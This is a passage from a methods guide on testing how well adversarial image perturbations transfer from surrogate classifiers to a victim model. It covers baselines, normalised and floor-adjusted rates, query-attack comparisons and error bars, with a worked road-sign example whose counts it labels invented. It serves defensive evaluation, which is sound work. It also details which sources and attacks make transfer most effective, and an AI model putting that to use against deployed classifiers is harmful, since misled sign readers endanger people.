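The report should then plot the transfer rate against similarity, with a point for every surrogate, including any that the tester moved to another group. A graph suits the evidence better than a pass mark because transfer between Schaeffer and colleagues' closely related models faded gradually with further training. If the rate stays high even for the least similar surrogates, the danger does not depend on the attacker having a close copy of the victim. If it falls steeply as similarity decreases,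 the attacker's knowledge matters a great deal, and the tester should be cautious about any single average.

Surrogates that share a checkpoint with the victim should have their own colour or graph. Pooling them with the rest could hide a pattern like the one in *AnchorRep*, where similarity predicted transfer well within families but not across them.

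## Setting the baselines and controls

A transfer rate of 30% could mean that the surrogate shares weaknesses with the victim. It could also mean that the victim gets many unaltered images wrong, that changes of this size damage any image, or that somebody tuned the attack unusually well. A rate of 3% could mean that the victim is safe or that the attack is poor. The tester can separate these explanations with a few comparisons, most of which take much less compute than training a surrogate.

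| Comparison | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Clean-correct subset | The target was already wrong before the attack |
| Random noise of equal size | Any change this large would have fooled the target |
| Strong white-box attack on the target | The rate is low only because the target is hard to fool |
| Same-recipe surrogate with a new seed | The attack works on no model except its source |
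| Query attack with a stated budget | Attackers without the weights must rely on a surrogate |
| Strongest available source model | The rate is low because the source is poor |
| Equal tuning of all attacks | One attack won because it had more compute or better settings |

### Removing mistakes the attack did not cause

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* shows how much the mistakes classifiers make without an attack can distort a result. The researchers ran AutoAttack on undefended ImageNet classifiers and tried the resulting images on defended ones, which got 29.26% wrong. The defended classifiers got 28.34% wrong with no attack, so the attack added less than one percentage point.

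The usual remedy is the clean-correct subset, the images that every model in the comparison labels correctly before any attack. For TA-Bench, Li and colleagues drew 5,000 such images from ImageNet. The subset gets smaller and easier with each model the tester adds, because the difficult images drop out. The tester should therefore settle the list of models first and report how many images remain.

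If the target includes a defence, the whole system has to classify an image correctly before that image is used to test an attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, adopt this rule but evidently did not apply it to purifiers, which are defences that clean an image before the classifier sees it. With a simple averaging filter as the purifier, the system correctly classified only 87.0% of the images it was supposed to get right without an attack. An ordinary attack appeared to succeed on 31.4% of these images, but up to 13 percentage points of that may be mistakes the system was already making.

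*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead counts an attack as successful if it changes the target model's predicted label. This excludes most errors the model made before the attack, but it also counts an attack that happens to correct one as a success.

### Random noise as the floor

To measure the floor, the tester moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget ε, choosing each direction at random, and runs the result through the target. A short calculation shows why this is a useful comparison. If *g* is the target's gradient, a white-box FGSM step raises the loss by about ε‖*g*‖₁, where ‖*g*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Random signs mostly cancel, so noise typically changes the loss by only about ε‖*g*‖₂, where ‖*g*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If all *n* entries are the same size, the ratio is

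$$\frac{\epsilon\|g\|_2}{\epsilon\|g\|_1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 150,000 pixel values, noise of 16/255 pushes the loss about as far as an aimed change of 0.04/255, a ratio of about 0.0026. If noise fools the target often, it has probably obscured details the target needs.

The tester should draw the baseline noise without looking at any model's outputs, and average the results over several draws. Mao and colleagues tried random patterns on commercial services, but they kept drawing until a pattern fooled their surrogate, so their method is a weak transfer attack and can't serve as the baseline.

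Real attacks produce more structured patterns than noise does, and this structure may do more damage. A useful extra control adds the change computed for one image to a different image. This keeps the pattern's texture but removes its fit to the picture. If the swapped changes work nearly as well as the originals, the attack depends little on the particular image.

Swapped changes can still exploit a weakness that the models share. Djilani and colleagues tested a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed on one model and added to every image. At a budget of 4/255, it fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 7.11% of images. With a larger budget, a similar pattern succeeded on about 71%.

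### The white-box ceiling and the normalised rate

A strong white-box attack on the target, with the same images and budget, shows how much damage is possible with full access. Dividing the transfer rate by this figure gives the normalised transfer rate:

$$\mathrm{NTR}(s\to t)=\frac{\mathrm{TR}(s\to t)}{\mathrm{WB}(t)}$$

where *s* is the source, *t* is the target and WB(*t*) is the target's own white-box success rate.

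Two results from Wang and colleagues show why transfer rates should be divided by the white-box success rate on the target model. PGD computed on an adversarially trained vision transformer, ViT-B, transferred to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a rate of 7.4%. PGD computed on the ResNet-50 itself succeeded only 32.2% of the time, so the normalised rate is 7.4/32.2, or 0.23. PGD computed on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 transferred to an ordinary one at a similar rate, 5.6%, but white-box PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 every time, so the normalised rate is only 0.056. By the normalised measure, the attack between the two adversarially trained models was about four times as effective.

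A weak white-box attack inflates the ratio. Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on what appears to be the same defended ResNet-50, also at 4/255, and it succeeded on 43.84% of images. Using that rate as the denominator would lower the ratio from 0.23 to 0.17, although the two groups used different images. Attacks designed for transfer can be especially poor choices for the white-box baseline. One of them, P2FA, fooled the defended ResNet-50 2.0% of the time with full access to the model.

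A normalised rate above 1 is a warning sign, as is a negative γ. Wang and colleagues tested systems that answer questions about images, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. Adversarial images computed on a system with the TeCoA image encoder fooled a system with the SimCLIP encoder 34.8% of the time. White-box images, computed on the SimCLIP system itself, succeeded 33.2% of the time, which gives a normalised rate of 1.05. With 500 images, a gap this small could be chance, but the white-box figure clearly isn't the highest success rate possible.

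The ratio can be badly distorted if the test isn't limited to images the target classifies correctly before the attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier got 12.7% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 14.0% under attack from a normally trained copy and 50.0% under white-box attack. Dividing the raw error rates gives 14.0/50.0, or 0.28. Subtracting 12.7% from both first gives 1.3/37.3, or 0.03. The tester should always report both rates along with their ratio, since the ratio alone doesn't show how vulnerable the target is.

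### A copy made with the same recipe

The tester can also train a surrogate with the victim's architecture, data and settings, changing only the random seed. This simulates an attacker who knows everything except the finished weights. If the victim started from a public checkpoint, the surrogate starts from the same one.

The same-recipe copy is mainly a check that the attack can transfer at all. If attacks from this copy and from an independent surrogate both fail, the attack may have overfitted to its source model, or the code may contain a mistake. If only attacks from the independent surrogate fail, its differences from the victim probably matter.

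For example, Mądry and colleagues' classifier got 35.8% of images wrong when the attack came from a same-recipe copy, or 23.1% after subtracting its ordinary mistakes. The normalised rate is 23.1/37.3, or 0.62, so the attack can transfer. The rate of 0.03 from the ordinary copy therefore reflects the choice of surrogate.

The copy does not set an upper limit on transfer, as Miller and Vosoughi's undertrained surrogates showed.

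### Attackers who can send queries

An attacker who can submit images and see the target's answers may not need a surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared attacks with and without surrogates on adversarially trained targets, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives success rates for two of the targets. All the surrogates were undefended models.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
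|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten transfer attacks | Surrogate | 2.92% | 1.14% |
| TREMBA | Surrogate and queries | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| SignFlip | Queries that return a label | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Square Attack | Queries that return scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | Full access | 43.84% | 25.98% |

The Square Attack row shows that an attacker with scores and enough queries could do more than five times as well as the transfer attacks. Someone who ran only the transfer attacks would miss this and conclude that keeping the ResNet-50's weights secret prevents almost all attacks. The attacker's gain depends on what the service reveals, since SignFlip, which uses only the final label, did little better than transfer.

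The baseline attack should use only the output that the service actually returns. Zheng and colleagues divide the query attacks in BlackboxBench into decision-based ones, which need only labels, and score-based ones, which need the model's scores. A score-based attack would be the wrong baseline for a service that returns only a label.

The number of queries matters as much as the type. *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (Maho, 2023) reports that query attacks need thousands of queries to find an adversarial example with little distortion. The ten per image that Arakelyan and colleagues allowed were too few, but a million would be unrealistic if the service blocks users after a thousand. The tester should base the query limit on the service's prices, rate limits and monitoring, and report success at several lower counts, such as 10, 100 and 1,000.

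Some attacks compute images on several surrogates and use the target's outputs to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. These attacks need a further control. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a baseline that weights every surrogate equally and queries the target only to check whether the attack has succeeded. In that comparison, adjusting the weights never beat the baseline.

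Being able to check whether each attempt succeeded is a considerable advantage on its own. If each of 20 attempts on an image has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real attempts on the same image are not independent, so the true gain is smaller. Even so, a transfer rate based on one attempt per image shouldn't be compared with the success rate of an attack that had 20 attempts.

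### How one surrogate can score 6% or 72%

Wang and colleagues show how much the attack, budget and source can affect a transfer rate. They used 500 ImageNet-style photographs that were classified correctly before any attack, and four ordinary classifiers: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. They ran PGD for ten steps. OPS, which transforms the input, was the best of six specialised transfer attacks when computed on the ResNet-50. The table gives the average transfer rate to the other ordinary classifiers.

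| Source | Attack | Budget | Goal | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 16/255 | Any wrong label | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50 | OPS | 16/255 | Any wrong label | 71.9% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B | PGD | 16/255 | Any wrong label | 78.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | OPS | 16/255 | Any wrong label | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 4/255 | Any wrong label | 2.8% |
| ResNet-50 | OPS | 4/255 | Any wrong label | 14.3% |
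| ResNet-50 | OPS | 16/255 | One chosen label | 11.7% |
| ResNet-50 | OPS | 4/255 | One chosen label | 0.3% |

With the same ResNet-50 source and budget, the transfer success rate was 6.2% with PGD and 71.9% with OPS. A tester who used only PGD would have concluded that the surrogate was useless or that the targets were safe.

Changing the source model had a similar effect. Plain PGD fooled ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B an average of 69.7% of the time from the adversarially trained Swin-B, compared with 5.9% from the ResNet-50. OPS from the ResNet-50 averaged 74.2% on the same two targets. PGD from the adversarially trained Swin-B has a slightly higher overall average than OPS from the ResNet-50, but the two overall averages cover different targets. The PGD average includes an ordinary Swin-B, which the attack fooled 95.6% of the time.

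A shared architecture did not guarantee transfer. At 4/255, PGD computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images (two out of 500), while PGD computed on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

Attacks transferred slightly more between adversarially trained classifiers, and the specialised attack, OPS, did about as well as PGD, averaging 5.9% against 5.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes models sensitive in similar places, so simple attacks transfer. Results from the image-question systems are consistent with this. SimCLIP and another encoder, FARE, are adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. At 4/255, attacks computed with FARE fooled the SimCLIP system 11.6% of the time, close to its white-box rate of 12.8%. Attacks computed with the original CLIP encoder never fooled the SimCLIP system. The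 two fine-tuned encoders evidently share weaknesses that attacks on the original encoder did not find.

The paper's highest average success rate at 4/255 is 80.4%, for attacks on purifiers. The source and all the targets in that experiment used the same ResNet-50 classifier with the same weights, so it was a grey-box test and doesn't estimate the danger from an attacker who lacks the classifier. The shared classifier can't fully explain the high rate, because attacks computed through a simple averaging filter fooled a system with the purifier DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for attacks computed through a purifier more like DiffPure.

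### Do large budgets measure damage to the image?

Wang and colleagues argue that high untargeted rates at 16/255 may come from distortion. A large change can make many classifiers mislabel an image even if they share no weakness. They therefore recommend a budget of 4/255 for the main result.

The size of the change alone can't explain why OPS fooled the other classifiers. PGD from the ResNet-50 had the same budget of 16/255 but fooled them only 6.2% of the time. If any change of that size ruined the image, PGD would have done about as well as OPS.

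Two changes with the same maximum size can differ greatly in how much they hide what is in the picture. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers are most sensitive in the parts of an image that show the object, whereas ordinary classifiers are sensitive in scattered pixels. An attack on a defended model may therefore disturb the object itself, making it harder for any classifier to recognise. The comparisons with random noise and swapped changes would help to test this, but the experiments included neither.

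Both explanations predict a large drop at the smaller budget, so the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't distinguish between them. If the target's loss rises roughly linearly with the budget, cutting the budget to a quarter also cuts the effect of a shared weakness to about a quarter.

The targeted result is better evidence. OPS at 16/255 made the other classifiers give a chosen wrong label 11.7% of the time. General damage to the image would rarely produce that label from 1,000 possible labels. At least part of OPS's success must therefore come from something the models share, though the targeted rate doesn't measure how much.

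A large budget may still be realistic. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't need the change to be invisible, and a misread sign is dangerous whatever the cause. But if noise causes nearly as many errors as the attack, we learn little about the surrogate. It is safest to test several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, and to plot the noise, transfer, query and white-box results together. Maho plots success against distortion in a similar way.

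### Giving every attack the same chance

TA-Bench shows how unequal tuning can make the wrong attack look best. Li and colleagues compared more than 30 attacks, using ten classifiers as both sources and targets and a budget of 8/255. A basic iterated FGSM fooled the other classifiers on 8.4% of images, averaged over all ten sources. Adding several known improvements (random noise, resizing and shifting of the input, random removal of patches from the perturbation, and a form of momentum) raised the average to 57.6%.

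This stronger baseline removed the advantage of most newer attacks. Adding one of them, NAA, to the basic method raised the score from 8.4% to 27.4%, but the improved method scored 57.4% with NAA and 57.6% without it.

Compute can have the same effect. The VT attack computes 20 gradients at each step, while a basic attack computes one. Li and colleagues gave simple baselines the same number of gradients and the same kinds of random input changes as VT and two similar attacks. The baselines did better in all three cases. Most of the attacks' apparent strength came from averaging over altered images, which a basic attack can do too.

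To tune the attacks fairly, the researchers chose each one's settings on 500 images that they did not use in the final test. They also tried the finished attacks on 15 further classifiers that they had not used for tuning. A tester can do the same by choosing settings with spare images and models other than the victim, and by giving every attack the same number of steps and gradients. The noise, query and white-box comparisons need the same care, because a carelessly run baseline makes the main result look better than it is.

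### Finding the strongest source

The best source can change with the attack. The table converts TA-Bench's accuracies into average transfer rates to the nine other classifiers.

| Source | Basic attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| ViT-B | 9.7% | 67.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 6.3% | 41.4% |

The best of the ten ordinary sources changed from ResNet-50 with the basic attack to ViT-B with the improved one. Even with the improved attack, choosing Inception-v3 instead of ViT-B would have lowered the measured danger by 26 points. Li and colleagues found that vision transformers were usually better sources than older convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-B also did well, as it did for Wang and colleagues. Moving OPS from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B raised its success rate on ViT-B from 65.0% to 92.8%.

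A surrogate's training affects how well attacks transfer, as does its architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently. One attack designed for transformers reduced the other classifiers' accuracy to 35.9% when it used ViT-B as the source, and to 18.6% when it used DeiT-B.

Many attacks use several surrogates at once, and the choice of surrogates can decide the result. Brau and colleagues list eight published attacks of this kind, whose original tests used between three and 20 surrogates, so comparing those results partly compares the number of surrogates. Even Djilani and colleagues used unequal numbers, giving the BASES attack ten surrogates, TREMBA four and most of the others one.

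How similar the surrogates are to the target also matters. *TransferBench* covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some, the surrogates come from the target's architecture family, while in others they come from different families or the target is adversarially trained. Attacks succeeded often with surrogates from the same family and far less often with surrogates from other families. The published attacks did worse than the simple baselines in every type of setting. Brau and colleagues conclude that earlier tests used surrogates that made the attacks look better than they were, and that similarity between surrogates and target explained most of the reported gains.

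The strongest source model is a control. It shouldn't replace the surrogate that represents the attacker, because it may have been trained on data the attacker couldn't get. The tester should choose it by how well its attacks transfer to other targets, as an attacker would have to, and report its result separately. If attacks from the fair surrogate succeed 10% of the time and those from the strongest source succeed 60% of the time, the 10% figure holds only if the attacker doesn't find a better model.

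### Are adversarially trained models better sources?

Three studies seem to disagree about whether adversarial training makes a model a better source. The table shows the percentage-point change in the targets' error rate when the researchers replaced ordinary sources with adversarially trained or otherwise defended ones. A positive number means that attacks from the defended source caused more errors.

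| Study | Images | Attack budget | Ordinary targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | ImageNet | 16/255 | +6.3 | +34.9 |
| *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* | ImageNet | 4/255 | −25.1 | +2.5 |
| The same study | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | −50.6 | +6.5 |
| Djilani and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | −35.2 | +6.4 |

All three agree that a defended source is better against a defended target. For ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues found that a defended source gave a modest benefit, while the other two found a large loss.

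Awad and colleagues did not restrict their test to images that the classifiers labeled correctly before the attack, and their defended classifiers got roughly a third of unaltered images wrong. Including those errors makes the absolute damage look too large, but it can't explain the disagreement, because the same errors occur whichever source the attack uses.

The budgets offer a better explanation. Awad and colleagues trained their source models to resist changes of 2/255 and then attacked them with 16/255, eight times as much. The other two studies took defended sources from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and attacked them with the same budgets. An attack that small often fails even on the source, which leaves few successful examples to transfer. For example, white-box PGD fooled Wang and colleagues' defended Swin-B 32.4% of the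 time at 4/255 and 92.4% at 16/255, and the adversarial examples made at 16/255 also fooled ordinary classifiers very often.

The strength of the defence may also matter. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that light adversarial training can improve a source model while heavy training makes it worse, and 2/255 is light by current standards.

The choice of attack also affects the comparison between ordinary and defended sources. In TA-Bench, adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's transfer rate by 40 points with the basic attack but lowered it by 7 with the improved one. A better attack helps an ordinary source much more than a defended one, so a weak attack makes the defended source look unusually good. LGV is a special case because it retrains the source at a high learning rate, which probably removes much of a defended source's defence. In Djilani and colleagues' test, LGV fooled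 the ordinary ResNet-50 87.39% of the time from an ordinary source and 81.34% from a defended one.

These differences probably explain most of the disagreement, but none of the three studies varied the strength of the defence and the attack budget separately. For now, a tester who doesn't know whether an attacker would use defended or undefended surrogates should test with both. On the defended Swin-L, switching to defended surrogates raised BASES's success rate from 1.26% to 12.55%.

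## From raw counts to a reported transfer rate: a worked example

A transfer test produces a few counts, which the tester must turn into a transfer rate. The example below shows the steps using invented numbers.

The victim is the road-sign classifier. Its makers started from a public checkpoint and fine-tuned every layer on their own photographs. The tester has built six surrogates and chosen 1,000 photographs that all six and the victim label correctly. Surrogates A, B and C were pretrained from scratch with different seeds, architectures and images, and represent outsiders who know only the task.

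The tester runs PGD on each surrogate with a budget of 8/255 and tests the resulting adversarial examples on the victim. The noise count is an average over ten random draws.

| Where the change to the image came from | Photographs that fooled the victim | Floor-adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on the victim | 960 | 1 |
| Victim's backbone with a new head | 780 | 0.81 |
| Public checkpoint, intermediate fine-tuning | 540 | 0.55 |
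| Public checkpoint, top half re-initialised | 410 | 0.41 |
| Pretrained from scratch, A | 150 | 0.14 |
| Pretrained from scratch, B | 210 | 0.20 |
| Pretrained from scratch, C | 180 | 0.17 |
| Random noise | 20 | 0 |

### The floor-adjusted share

The last column places each attack between the noise floor and the white-box ceiling. If *s* is the number of successes from the surrogate, *n* the number from noise and *w* the number from the white-box attack,

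$$\text{share}=\frac{s-n}{w-n}$$

For the surrogate with a new head, this is (780 − 20)/(960 − 20) = 760/940, or 0.81. The three surrogates pretrained from scratch average 180 successes, which gives 160/940, or 0.17.

The normalised rate, *s*/*w*, would be 0.81 for the new head and 0.19 for the scratch average, so subtracting the noise makes little difference here, though it matters more when the budget is large. If noise had fooled the victim 120 times, the normalised rate for the scratch average would still be 0.19, but the floor-adjusted share would fall to 60/840, or 0.07.

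The subtraction makes sense if noise always fools the target model on the same 20 photographs and both attacks succeed on them too. Dropping those photographs leaves *s* − 20 successes for the surrogate and *w* − 20 for the white-box attack, and the ratio of the two is the floor-adjusted share. If noise fools the model on photographs where the transferred attack fails, the formula subtracts too much. The tester can check each photograph for this.

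The ceiling needs a similar check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends comparing attacks on each example as well as on average. If a transferred attack fools the victim on any of the 40 photographs where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack was not as strong as it could have been. The error can't be large in this study, because even if a perfect attack fooled the victim on all 1,000 photographs, the share for the new head would only fall from 0.81 to 0.78.

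Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random patterns on each example to check that random search doesn't beat the white-box attack. The result of that search is not the noise count *n*.

### Two error bars for the same result

Attacks from A, B and C succeeded 540 times in 3,000 attempts, or 18%. The simplest error bar treats each attempt as a separate observation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for scores that are either 0 or 1, which here works out as

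$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times0.82}{3000}}\approx0.014$$

The pooled result is therefore 18% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

The other error bar treats the three surrogates as the sample. Their transfer rates are 15%, 21% and 18%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the error is

$$4.30\times\frac{3}{\sqrt{3}}\approx7.5\text{ points}$$

The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30 because three surrogates give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The new value comes from a t-distribution table published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2015). The result is now 18% plus or minus 7.5 points, or a floor-adjusted share of 0.17 plus or minus 0.08.

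### Why the surrogate is the unit

The second error bar is the right one for a claim about untested models. The 3,000 attempts cover many photographs but only three surrogates. With 100,000 photographs, the pooled error would shrink to about 0.14 points, but the error over surrogates would barely change. The random choice of photographs would normally make the three rates differ by only about 1.2 points, so most of the 3-point spread must come from differences between the surrogates.

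Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. An experiment on one checkpoint supports conclusions about that checkpoint, but not necessarily about the training procedure that produced it.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. For example, ten pups from one treated mother are not ten independent tests of the treatment. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed studies that treated parent animals and measured the effects on their offspring, and found that 46% had this kind of error and only 22% clearly replicated the right unit.

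The mistake is easy to make in transfer tests because the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added. Awad and colleagues averaged each main result over 32 source-target pairs, but these came from four surrogates and eight targets, so the sample size for a claim about unseen surrogates is four.

Pooling can be reasonable if the claim is only about A, B and C, for instance because they are the three public models that every attacker would download. NIST's *New Report* on AI evaluation (2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. The two need different error bars, and the evaluator should say which they mean.

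Even then, the 3,000 attempts are not independent, because each photograph appears three times, forming what Miller calls a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for clusters tripled the standard error. In the road-sign study, counting each photograph as one observation gives an error of 2.4 points, a safe upper limit for this narrower claim.

Chance in the choice of photographs can also affect the wider claim. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 pretraining seeds for each and sentences about 60 occupations. The p-value (lower means stronger evidence of a difference) was 0.005 when they allowed only for chance in the seeds, 0.053 when they allowed only for chance in the occupations, and 0.132 when they allowed for both. Here, with 1,000 photographs and three surrogates, allowing for chance in the photographs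 as well as the surrogates would widen the error only from 7.5 points to at most about 7.8.

### What more surrogates buy

An individual attacker will probably have one surrogate, whose transfer rate may be far from the average. NIST's *Prediction Limits* page gives a formula for this case. For one new surrogate, the interval is

$$\bar{x}\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

where *x̄* is the average rate, *s* the standard deviation, *n* the number of surrogates tested and *t* the multiplier from the table. If the standard deviation stays at 3 points, the errors are as follows.

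| Surrogates tested | Multiplier *t* | Error on the average | Error for one new surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 27.0 points | 46.7 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | 7.5 points | 14.9 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.7 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.1 points | 7.1 points |

Based on the three surrogates, a fourth of the same kind could plausibly have a transfer rate anywhere from 3% to 33%. Training two more would halve the margin of error on the average transfer rate, which is a good reason to do so.

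These intervals assume that transfer rates follow a bell curve, and NIST warns that the prediction formula is less reliable with small samples. The intervals also assume that the surrogates resemble random draws from the models attackers might build. If a tester always uses the same pretraining images, no formula can estimate from the results how much transfer rates vary with the choice of images.

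### Mean, worst case or whole range

The mean is the right summary when many attackers each build their own surrogate. If hundreds of outsiders trained models like A, B and C, about 18% of their attacks would succeed, and the victim model's developers could use that figure to estimate the total damage.

A determined attacker may train several surrogates and keep the best one, so the worst case, here 21%, matters more if a single success would do serious harm. But the highest observed rate tends to rise as the tester adds surrogates. If rates followed a bell curve with a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of three would average 20.5% and the highest of ten 22.6%. A worst case is therefore hard to interpret without the number of surrogates tested. Cox and Bunzel argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible, so the true worst case may be higher than any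 rate the tester has observed.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a stricter count for testing defences, in which an example counts as a failure if any attack works on it. Suppose at least one of A, B and C produces a successful attack on 310 of the photographs. An attacker who can try all three on each sign would succeed 31% of the time, well above the rate for the best single surrogate. For an attacker with one attempt per sign, 31% is only an upper bound.

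With only a few surrogates, it is best to report every rate, or at least the mean and range, such as "18% on average, 15% to 21% across three surrogates". *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which tests network intrusion detection systems, reports the mean, median, standard deviation and range of attack success. Its strongest attacks had median success rates of 0.82 to 0.88. However, it computes the attacks on one surrogate and reports the spread across target models, so the spread doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of surrogate.

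A range of transfer rates can also be mislabelled. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reports results for the worst-, median- and best-defended surrogates, ranked by resistance to white-box attacks. That resistance did not predict transfer, so these three might not include the surrogates whose attacks transfer most or least.

### Measuring how large the change must be

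Every count in the road-sign study depends on the budget. Maho and colleagues argue that a success rate alone can mislead for this reason. A source that is hard to fool needs a large change, and a change that large may fool a weaker target even if its direction is poor. Their measure compares how far an image has to move before the target makes a mistake:

1. Compute an attack on the source and keep only its direction.
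2. Move the image in that direction until the target's label changes, and record the distortion, which is roughly the average change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255.
3. Record the distortions needed by a strong white-box attack and a strong query attack on the same target.
4. Average each kind of distortion over the images and compute

$$T=\frac{\bar d_{query}-\bar d_{transfer}}{\bar d_{query}-\bar d_{white}}$$

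A score of 1 means the transferred attack is as efficient as the white-box attack, and 0 means it is as efficient as the query attack. If the white-box attack needs an average distortion of 0.2, the query attack 10 and the transferred attack 6, *T* is 4/9.8, or 0.41. If the transferred attack needs 14, *T* is −0.41. *T* uses a query attack as its floor, while the floor-adjusted share uses random noise, so a value of 0.17 means different things on the two measures.

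Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers on 100 photographs, excluding sources from the target's architecture family. The query attacks made up to 2,000 queries per photograph and used only the target's label. Against CoatLite-small, a randomly picked source had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query attack. Over all targets, random sources averaged a score of −0.16 with DI, the best of the three transfer attacks tested.

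The researchers conclude that transfer is much less of a threat than people assume unless the attacker picks the source well. Their evidence that the source matters is strong, but their comparison with query attacks does less to show that transfer is a minor threat, because an attacker who cannot send 2,000 queries may still have to rely on a surrogate. The average also gives heavy weight to a few very difficult images. In one example, a random source needed a distortion of 35.9 and the best source 5.6. A test with a budget of 8/255 would count the first as one failure, however large the distortion, so a source with a negative score could still have a respectable transfer rate at that budget.

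### Picking a source, and what it does to a no-query claim

For each image, the attacker picks the candidate source model with the highest FiT, which Maho and colleagues define as the product of two scores. The first measures how similar the candidate's answers are to the target's on 200 ordinary photographs. The second measures how little distortion the candidate's attack on the image needs to fool the attacker's other models.

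| How the attacker picks the source | Queries used to pick it | Average *T* with DI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | −0.16 |
| Similarity to the target | 200 | 0.18 |
| Success against the attacker's other models | 0 | 0.38 |
| FiT (both) | 200 | 0.40 |
| Best source for each image, known in hindsight | – | 0.52 |

An attack can't be reported as needing no queries if its source was picked with FiT. The 200 photographs are unaltered, but the attacker still sends them to the target and uses the answers. Suya and colleagues class attacks that combine surrogates and queries as "hybrid", including those that use queries only to choose the most transferable model. A result obtained with FiT therefore applies to an attacker who can make at least 200 queries, but not to one who has to send a malicious file to a stranger's computer and gets no reply.

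The queries also add very little. Choosing sources by their success against other models gave 0.38 without any, compared with 0.40 for FiT. (All the scores assume that the attacker can find the exact point where the target's label changes, which in practice takes a few more queries per image, so even the 0.38 is not a strict no-query result.)

In the road-sign study, a tester who picked B because it worked best on the victim would have used 3,000 of the victim's outputs, so the 21% would not be a no-query rate. If the tester instead chose B by attacking unrelated road-sign classifiers, the 21% could be reported as a no-query rate.

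### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for testing defences and warned readers not to follow it mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. The same warning applies to this shorter list for transfer tests. The right-hand column shows what the tester would write for the main result of the road-sign study.

| What to report | Entry for the road-sign study |
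|---|---|
| The attacker | Knows only the task, has no checkpoint and makes one attempt per image |
| Direction of the attack | Computed on the surrogate, tried on the victim |
| Surrogates | Three, with the data, architecture, seed, accuracy and stopping point of each, and a list of any discarded |
| Similarity to the victim | Scores for all three, with a cut-off chosen before the attack |
| Images | 1,000 that all seven models label correctly, with each model's accuracy before this selection |
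| Attack | Untargeted PGD at 8/255, with the number and size of steps, and how the tester chose them |
| Checks on the attack | Success rises with the budget, and doubling the number of steps doesn't raise it further |
| Raw counts | 150, 210 and 180 from the surrogates, 960 white-box, 20 from noise |
| Result | Mean 18%, range 15% to 21%, floor-adjusted share 0.17 |
| Uncertainty | ±7.5 points on the mean, with three surrogates as the sample |
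| Queries to the victim | None while building or choosing surrogates or tuning the attack |
| Materials | Code, surrogate weights and the adversarial images |

The surrogates made from the public checkpoint need a separate list.

### Three faulty conclusions from the same counts

The 78% success rate applies to an attacker who has obtained the victim's finished backbone, because the surrogate used to measure it contains that backbone. The victim's makers never published the backbone, so 78% should not be reported as the rate for outsiders. For outsiders who know only the task, the measured rates are 15% to 21%. An outsider with the public checkpoint could reach at least 54%, and perhaps more, since the study didn't include a directly fine-tuned surrogate or the backbone attack.

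Attacks from the re-initialised surrogate transferred less well (41%) than attacks from the surrogate made by intermediate fine-tuning (54%), but this doesn't show that re-initialising the top half makes surrogates more independent. The tester trained only one surrogate by each method. If both methods vary between runs as much as A, B and C did, the error on the 13-point difference is 4.30 × 3 × √2, or about 18 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The re-initialised surrogate may also be a poorer source of attacks. To compare the methods, the tester would need to train several surrogates by each and test their attacks on an unrelated model.

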